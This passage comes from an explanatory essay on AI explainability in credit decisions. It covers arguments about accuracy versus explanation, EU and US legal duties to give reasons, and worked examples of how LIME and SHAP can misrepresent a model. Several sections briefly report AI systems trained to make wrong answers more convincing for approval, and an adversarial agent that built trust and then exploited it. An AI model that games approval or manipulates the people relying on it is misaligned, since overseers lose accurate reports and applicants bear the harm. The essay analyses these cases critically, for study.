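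10,000 × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005⁻³⁶) ≈ £304

If the assistant's figure is £340, she will find the mistake within a minute, however confident the assistant sounds. She doesn't need an explanation because she can check the answer directly, so Premise 1 is false in this case.

The claim that requiring explanations protects a decision maker is much more plausible when the output is a prediction, such as "this applicant will default within three years". A loan officer can confirm the applicant's income and missed payments, but both are compatible with default and with full repayment. She can't check the prediction when she makes her decision, and if she declines the loan, she will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A doctor who receives a prediction of schizophrenia from Deep Patient is in the same position.

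Some answers fall between these extremes, and a person could check them if she had more time. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the passage in front of them and still approved most of the wrong answers, because three minutes was not enough. So premise 1 should be narrowed to cases where checking the answer directly takes more time or knowledge than the person has. These cases still include many high-stakes decisions, because many rest on predictions about default, reoffending or illness.

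The officer also has the file and her own experience to check the output against, so she will catch a recommendation to lend to someone with no income. These help less in borderline cases, where she has no firm view of her own and a persuasive system has the most influence.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

An officer who can't judge an individual prediction may still know how often the system has been right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses several philosophers who think this is enough to justify trusting the system. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor is justified in trusting an AI system's chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well on tests, but it would still fail their standard because experts know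 that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. To apply the standard, somebody therefore has to know what kind of information the system uses, but not how it combines that information.

Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. London argues that if hospitals insist on explanations and get less accurate systems as a result, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. His argument assumes that explainability reduces accuracy, which researchers dispute.

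Some simple arithmetic supports the accuracy camp. Suppose that a system gives the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 loan files, and that the officer would get 800 right by herself. If she signs every recommendation, 900 decisions are right. Reviewing them improves on this only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. If she catches a share *c* of the 100 wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects a share *a* of the 900 right ones, the number of right decisions is:

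900 × (1 − *a*) + 100 × *c*

This is more than 900 only if *c* is more than nine times *a*. For a system with accuracy *p*, *c* ÷ *a* has to exceed *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). At 99 per cent accuracy, the officer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Few reviewers could manage that, so human review of a very accurate system can easily make decisions worse.

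But the officer can't tell from the system's overall accuracy which 100 recommendations are wrong. An explanation could help her find them if it looked different when the recommendation was wrong.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person decides whether to follow it. In one experiment he describes, participants told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those told it was only 60 per cent accurate still agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. In another, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, which suggests that the more accurate system made them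 less attentive.

These studies show that accuracy alone is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. The recruiters might have done just as well with fewer candidates to assess or with a warning about the system's mistakes. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these problems, its results give no reason to reject it.

Cognitive hacking raises a further difficulty for the accuracy camp. An accuracy test compares the recommendation ŷ with the true outcome. A vendor who adjusts the tone changes how often the officer's decision d follows ŷ, but not ŷ itself, so the system's score would stay the same. A strict defender of accuracy might even welcome the new tone, since the officer in the example does best by signing everything. But the tone would influence her just as much after an update that made the system less accurate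 than she is.

### Knowing a system without understanding it

Soldiers, like loan officers, have to decide when to rely on a system they don't fully understand. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that they mostly need to predict its behaviour, and that testing, training and long familiarity are better for this than explanations. He compares an opaque weapon system to a combat dog. The dog's handler can't see into its mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs' motives better but still be worse at predicting what this particular dog will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts that describing them would help a stranger much.

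Wood accepts that explanations help engineers to train a system and find out why it failed. He is more sceptical about their use in combat. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations during a mission. Where a human does supervise, a long explanation takes too much time, and a short one is likely to omit the factors behind a mistake. He also worries that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality and neglect training. His example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor coordination between people and machines, and thinks a more explainable system would not have addressed the cause.

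Wood's argument is convincing for a system whose developers want it to behave well, and he says he assumes good faith. In cognitive hacking, that good faith is in doubt. The adversary in the trust game of Dezfouli and colleagues repaid its partners generously until they trusted it, then cut its repayments. A partner who relied on familiarity would have felt most confident just before losing money. Experience with a system is good evidence about its future behaviour only if nobody has designed or trained it to exploit that experience.

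### Reasons that don't depend on hacking

Explanations may also be valuable after the decision. Buijsman argues that without reasons, it is harder to challenge a decision or prevent the same mistake from happening again. A rejected applicant who knows what data the bank used can correct a wrong figure. If the figures are right but the system drew a bad conclusion from them, she needs to know the reasoning to argue against it.

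Engineers need to know what went wrong before they can fix it, but they don't always need the system to explain it. Buijsman mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because their software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. People could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but many mistakes have less obvious causes.

Other philosophers start from the person the decision affects. Buijsman reports that Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in 2022 as part of a right to informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to navigate systems of rules to reach their goals, and to hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. If a rejected applicant learns that two missed payments counted against her, she can keep up her payments for a year and apply again. If the payments were actually on time, she can send the bank her statements. She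 can do neither if the bank tells her only that the system is 90 per cent accurate.

On this view, people should be able to influence decisions about their own lives even if that doesn't improve the outcomes. Buijsman finds related ideas in the work of Seth Lazar and Chan. Lazar thinks that explanations are necessary to make the power of AI systems democratically legitimate. Chan, who writes on medical ethics, argues that doctors can't fully respect patients' autonomy unless they can explain a diagnosis.

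The applicant's interest in an explanation also gives the officer some protection. The applicant hasn't spent months reading the system's confident prose, and she has a strong motive to find fault with its reasons. If the system's output has led the officer to refuse a loan wrongly, the applicant may notice. This works only for refusals, because an applicant whose loan is wrongly approved is unlikely to complain. The explanation must also be faithful to the real grounds for the decision. If it cites late payments when the real ground was her home address, a year of paying on time won't change the result.

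People can also hold a bank to account without explanations of individual decisions. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that a bank can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without knowing how the model works. A bank could similarly look for persuasive tuning by checking whether officers accept more recommendations after a change in wording. Publishing the system's goals, error rates and biases would also let people object to the system as a whole. Buijsman supports such measures but points out that they do little for someone who thinks the system is acceptable in general but got her own case wrong.

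Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general rule that AI systems must be explainable. He agrees that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, call for an explanation, but the need depends on the decision and the harm it could do, and many uses of AI are harmless. When a decision does require an explanation, he thinks machine learning should not make that decision.

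According to Robbins, explanations are meant to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. To do that, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable. The catch mentioned in his title is that if people know this, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program, which makes machine learning redundant.

This argument does not seem to hold for lending. The officer can agree that income and missed payments are proper grounds without knowing how much weight each should carry, which a model can learn from past loans. She can also recognise an improper ground, such as the applicant's religion, without a complete list of proper ones. The problem is more serious for a system like Deep Patient. If nobody knows which entries in a medical record ought to predict schizophrenia, a doctor could read a fully accurate list of the model's grounds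 and still be unable to tell whether they were good.

### Are people any easier to explain?

Loan officers can also be wrong about their own reasons. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from AI systems than from people is a double standard, because people often rely on hunches, make mistakes about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If society accepts such reasons from a judge, they argued, it should accept simplified reasons from a machine. Zerilli later proposed that an AI system's explanations are good enough if they let people predict its outputs at least as well as human decision makers' explanations let people predict their decisions.

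Psychologists have found examples of people inventing reasons for their choices. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they liked the box or that their mother used it, and nobody mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly switched the pictures before asking them to justify their choice. They noticed the switch only 25 per cent of the time. When they missed it, they readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

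Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an officer in the US Army Reserve, concludes that explainable AI might one day make military decisions more transparent than human ones. Her conclusion assumes that research on explainable AI succeeds, so it does not defend the explanations available when she wrote.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people, unlike explanation programs, commit themselves to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires somebody equally inexperienced, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she tends to bring her later decisions into line with the reason she gave. Even if experience had little to do with the first rejection, it can become a real reason for the next one.

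Follow-up studies give this some support. People who had justified the switched photograph later chose the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. In a study of political opinions, researchers gave participants false feedback about their answers. Many accepted it and explained views they had not expressed. The change in their views persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

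Peters contrasts this with a program that explains a black box after the fact. He imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that attributes the prediction to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. Giving "age" as the reason doesn't change the model, which will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices the error and corrects it.

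Peters sets out only to refute the claim that people and machines are always equally opaque, and his reply does that. But he says he knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. The recruiter's future consistency also doesn't help the person she has already rejected. Peters was writing about separate explanation programs, so the contrast may not hold for a language model that writes its reasons before its answer and may be influenced by them.

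However, participants in the follow-up studies became attached to opinions that an experimenter had planted, and giving reasons seemed to strengthen the attachment. If a lending system has steered an officer towards a bad decision, requiring her to write down her own reasons could make her more committed to it.

A stricter standard for machines may be fair even if people are just as opaque. A colleague who gives bad reasons influences the few people who work with him, and they can watch how he behaves in other situations. One lending system may advise thousands of loan officers, and its developer can test which reasons the officers accept. Peters also discusses Jocelyn Maclure's argument that institutions use professional norms and checks by other people to compensate for the weaknesses of individual judgement. A judge's account of her own motives may be unreliable, but other people can examine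 the reasons she gives in her judgment.

### What explanations would have to achieve

In the example of the thousand loan files, the result depends heavily on the remaining premises. Suppose that all 100 wrong recommendations rest on bad grounds, that the explanation reveals those grounds in 80 per cent of cases, and that the officer notices the problem in half of those. She then catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or 40 files. To make fewer errors overall, she must mistakenly reject fewer than 40 of the 900 right ones, which is about 4 per cent. If the explanations reveal the bad grounds in only 20 per cent of cases, she catches 10 files, and she would catch only 20 even if she noticed every problem they revealed.

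An explanation is faithful if it reveals the real grounds for a decision. Peters quotes an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that a completely faithful explanation of a black-box model would be equivalent to the model and would make it unnecessary. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave something out. Researchers have to find out how often explanations omit what mattered to the decision.

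Bad reasons can also be hard to notice. Kovite describes an exchange before US forces mistakenly attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing about 40 civilians. A member of the air crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This assumed that the crew had the right building, which was also in doubt. The crew had asked for a reason and received a bad one, and the attack went ahead. Many other things went wrong that night, so the case doesn't show how often people miss a bad reason, but it shows that asking for a reason may not be enough.

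Premise 4 matters because an explanation gives a vendor more opportunities to influence the officer. A vendor can do little with the single word "decline", but it can adjust the content, order and tone of a paragraph of reasons. Kovite quotes researchers who warned against explanations "optimized to hide undesirable attributes of the system". Peters adds that people may trust a machine's reasons because they are used to hearing reasons from other people, who usually try to act consistently with what they say. A vendor could benefit from that trust even if the reasons were unrelated to how its system worked.

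## What explanations does the law require?

Lenders in the EU and the US have to give reasons for some decisions. Most of these requirements protect the applicant, who hears the reasons after the decision, and do little for the loan officer, who has to judge the system's recommendation beforehand. In the EU, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and a directive on consumer credit. In the US, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with detailed rules called Regulation B.

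| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data | The person the decision is about | The logic of an automated decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The applicant | How it assessed creditworthiness |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
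| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's developer | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the outputs |
| Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal |

Each rule mainly protects whoever receives the explanation, so only Article 13 is meant to help the decision maker. The AI Act also covers human oversight and bans manipulation, but neither provision requires anyone to explain a particular output.

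### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

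If the officer weighs the file and makes her own decision, the decision may not be "solely" automated. But her signature does not always take it outside Article 22. In *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about the credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank whose officers accept nearly every agency score would probably meet that test. The applicant therefore has the clearest right to an explanation under the GDPR when the officer contributes least to the decision.

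### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency replied that it did not have to say more because of its trade secrets.

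An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court did not think was enough for her to understand her score. She received nothing further. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty, so CK went to court again.

The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the explanation was also untrue. The information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the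 agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its reasoning resembles Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy, that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complex. Handing over a formula or describing every step is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain the difference.

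The Court added that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The scorecard from the loan example shows how much choice this leaves to the bank. The applicant scored 0 and needed 10. Any one of these changes would have been sufficient:

- one missed payment instead of two: 20 − 15 − 10 + 15 = 10
- debt payments of 40 per cent of income or less: 20 − 0 − 20 + 15 = 15
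- five years in the job instead of three: 20 − 15 − 20 + 25 = 10

All three statements are faithful to the calculation. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument could mention only the years in the job, which the applicant is unlikely to dispute. The ruling leaves open whether one statement of the bank's choosing would be enough.

The Court ruled out the Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company can then compare the explanation with the real calculation, but only after a dispute has begun.

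### What the AI Act adds for applicants

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations". The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a loan applicant has this right even if a loan officer reviewed her file carefully. But the article applies only where no other EU law already gives her the same right.

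The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive will soon require explanations in consumer lending. EU countries must apply it from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The European Parliament's summary describes a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Under Article 18(8), as reproduced on the legal site Lawplayer, this right includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, with its logic and risks. Because automated processing only has to be involved, the directive applies even when a loan officer weighs a score alongside other factors. Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore matter more in areas such as hiring than in consumer lending.

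### What it adds for the decision maker

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions they supply must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige a developer to build such features. A bank could receive good instructions and still not know why the system made a particular recommendation.

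Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule against overreliance, but it covers only awareness of the bias and doesn't limit how many wrong recommendations an overseer accepts.

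Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to lending systems and others on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The Commission can also limit both articles for those products where other EU law protects people equally well. Neither article helps military commanders, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

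The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but not Article 86. The official AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. It is uncertain, however, whether an applicant can use the right today. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system legally has that status yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators chose not to postpone the article.

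The second reason is an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the companies that sell and use it will be subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could let a bank with an old lending system avoid Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

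### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the exemption for older systems does not affect it.

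The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated. In lending, a vendor might manipulate the loan officer, and the applicant would suffer the consequences. The ban could therefore protect a decision maker directly, without requiring anyone to give her an explanation.

A company can break either kind of rule while obeying the other. Suppose a vendor attaches a faithful list of reasons to each recommendation, but tests different tones until it finds one that stops officers from questioning the recommendations. The applicant may receive everything the GDPR entitles her to, while the vendor risks breaching the ban. In CK's case, the agency failed to explain its assessment, but nobody claimed that it had manipulated the phone company.

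The ban is also narrower than the definition of cognitive hacking. If a confident tone persuades the officer to refuse someone who would have defaulted, it has exploited her judgement, but significant harm may be hard to show. The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply when no one chose the technique. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to make wrong answers more convincing because their reward depended on approval. A developer could say it had no such purpose, and a regulator could reply that the article also covers deceptive techniques and takes their effect into account.

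### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Once an application is complete, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of the outcome. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes official comments on these duties. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

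Suppose the black box recommended "decline" because of the applicant's home address, and the bank refused her on that basis. The bank has to name the address even if its connection with repayment is unclear. It can't cite the missed payments instead just because they sound more sensible. An appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, adds that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if that wasn't the factor it used. But the bank doesn't have to say how or why the address counted against her.

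The comments also cover decisions that combine a score with a person's judgement. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. So if the officer acted on the false explanation about missed payments, they became a real reason for her decision, and the notice should list both the missed payments and the address.

For scoring systems, the comments accept several methods of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give different reasons for the same refusal on the scorecard:

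| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Debts | −15 | −7 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | −12 |
| Years in job | 15 | 14 | 27 |
| Total | 0 | 11 | 21 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the applicant loses most on missed payments (10 points) and debts (8). Compared with all applicants, she loses most on years in the job (12) and debts (9). A bank that gives two reasons would therefore mention her missed payments under the first method but not the second. The second method also makes her time in the job a reason for refusal, even though it added 15 points to her score. The comments don't set a number of reasons, but they advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

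If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, including up to four key factors that lowered any credit score it used (five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them). Those factors explain the score and don't replace the reasons for refusing the loan.

The CFPB had also issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that relied on the checklist in the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". Lenders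 have lost the regulator's guidance on AI, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in Regulation B and its comments.

### Must the explanation be faithful?

Two rules come close to requiring a faithful explanation, though no rule uses the word "faithful". The GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the US comments require the factors "actually considered or scored". A false explanation about missed payments would fail both standards, however plausible it was. Article 86 of the AI Act has no equivalent wording, although a court might interpret "meaningful" in the same way.

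The GDPR and Regulation B both concern what the bank tells the applicant. The officer reads a separate text before she decides, and neither regulation requires the vendor to make that text faithful.

Applicants will also find it hard to tell when a bank has broken the rule. The Vienna court asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, and the CJEU did not require the agency to give her the comparison scores that the expert had wanted. A US applicant whose notice reads "missed payments" would have similar trouble checking that reason. If the model is a black box, the bank itself may not know which factors mattered. It then relies on a post hoc method to identify them, and different methods can identify different factors for the same decision.

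## Do post hoc explanations describe what the model did?

If a bank uses a post hoc method to explain why it refused a loan, premise 2 requires the explanation to show the real grounds for the refusal. The common methods measure how the model's output changes when its input changes. But several accounts of the grounds can fit the same model, and the method's settings can determine which one the loan officer sees.

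LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are the best-known post hoc explanation methods for loan files and similar data. The classic criticisms appeared between 2018 and 2022, and researchers were still working on the same problems in 2026.

Post hoc explanations can be checked against a simple invented model whose workings are known. The model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.9 if she has a low income and lives in a certain postcode area, and at 0.1 otherwise. The applicant in this example meets both conditions, so she scores 0.9. The correct explanation is that neither fact raises the score without the other.

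### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave quite simply near one particular case, so LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
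2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the copies through the black box and record its outputs.
4. Let a copy count for more the closer it is to the original.
5. Find the simple sum of a few parts that best reproduces the outputs, and report how much each part adds or subtracts.

In mathematical form, LIME chooses the explanation ξ(x) for a case x as follows:

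ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. "Argmin" means the candidate with the smallest total. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice can be a limit on the number of parts. L measures how badly g reproduces the black box's outputs:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, z′ lists which parts are present, and πₓ(z) is how much the copy counts.

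The tiny credit model has only four possible inputs. The original scores 0.9, and the copies with a different income, a different postcode or both each score 0.1. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at −0.1 and adds 0.4 for the low income and 0.4 for the postcode. It predicts 0.7 for the original, 0.3 for each copy with one change, and −0.1 for the copy with two. Every prediction is wrong by 0.2, and a risk of −0.1 is impossible.

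This explanation correctly gives the two facts equal weight, but it wrongly implies that a low income would raise the risk in any postcode. The figures also depend on a setting that controls how much nearby copies count. If they count for more, both contributions rise from 0.4 towards 0.8, although the model has not changed.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple sum may fit badly if the model is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. An explanation can also miss the cause if it is built from the wrong parts. For example, removing patches from a photograph will not reveal that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tint.

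"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on models that predicted whether a product review was positive. These models were interpretable and used at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME explains those models accurately, but nobody can run the same test on a black box, because the right answer is unknown.

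LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it picks the altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenged that view and counted the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP: sharing out the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features of the loan file, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a reference population.

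The method reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. The order can matter, so it averages over all possible orders. For feature i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

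Suppose the reference population is 800 past applicants. Of these, 400 have low incomes, 300 live in the postcode area, and 100 belong to both groups. Those 100 score 0.9 and the other 700 score 0.1, so the average is 0.2. To find the expected score when only the applicant's income is known, we give all 800 people her low income and keep their postcodes unchanged. Now 300 people score 0.9 and 500 score 0.1, so the average is 0.4. The same calculation with her postcode gives 0.5.

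If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4, an increase of 0.2. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, an increase of 0.4. Its share is the average of these increases, 0.3. The postcode's increases are 0.3 and 0.5, so its share is 0.4. The two shares add up to the 0.7 difference between the average score and hers, and the postcode ranks first.

The bank could equally well compare her with 800 applicants from another region, of whom 300 have low incomes, 600 live in the postcode area, and 100 again are in both groups.

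| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with neither feature known | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With income only | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| With postcode only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income's share | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Postcode's share | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The model and the applicant are the same, but now income ranks first by a wide margin. Most people in the second population live in the postcode area, so living there does little to set her apart. Both sets of shares correctly compare her with their respective populations. But an officer who sees "income 0.5, postcode 0.2" will probably think the model relied mainly on income, when it treats the two facts identically.

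Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out the score has three reasonable properties: the shares add up to the output, missing features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof takes the expected scores as given, so it doesn't determine which population to use or how to calculate those scores. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over people who share the applicant's known features, and the method used above is a common approximation to it. The exact definition gives shares of 0.32 for income and 0.38 for the postcode in the first population, and 0.42 and 0.28 in the second, so the ranking still reverses.

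Calculating the shares exactly for a real model can also take too much computation. Twenty features have more than a million possible subsets, and several hundred have far too many for any computer to work through, so programs estimate the shares from samples.

### Would a higher income have helped?

A rejected applicant who reads that her income added to her risk will probably assume that earning more would reduce it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Shapley value does not in general support this conclusion. Two invented models that use only income show why.

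| Income | £28,000 | £30,000 (the applicant) | £32,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Risk under model B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose the reference population has equal numbers of people earning £28,000, £32,000 and £50,000. Their average risk is 0.4 under either model. The applicant's risk is 0.5, and income is the only feature, so its share is the whole difference, 0.1, under both models. A small pay rise would help her under model A and harm her under model B, but no one could tell from the 0.1 which model the bank had used.

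The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average. "Linear" means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, another popular method. Suppose that somebody uses such an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Specificity and sensitivity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. The theorem states:

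specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50 per cent on both, and no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination. This result applies only to models flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere, which include neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to a plain scorecard, where these methods recover the true effects.

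A worst-case guarantee might matter little if the worst case is rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 cases per network. They tested whether they could use an attribution to predict if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

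In SHAP's defense, it was designed to divide up a difference from an average, not to predict the effect of a pay rise. But researchers have used it to judge whether changing an input would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can run the applicant's file again with a higher income. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real sensitivities found. The example assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change. A bank with access to the model could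 easily do that many runs.

### Saliency maps: which pixels mattered?

For a photograph or a medical scan, the usual explanation is a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels most relevant to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed very slightly. If S is the score and x is the image, the map is:

E(x) = ∂S ÷ ∂x

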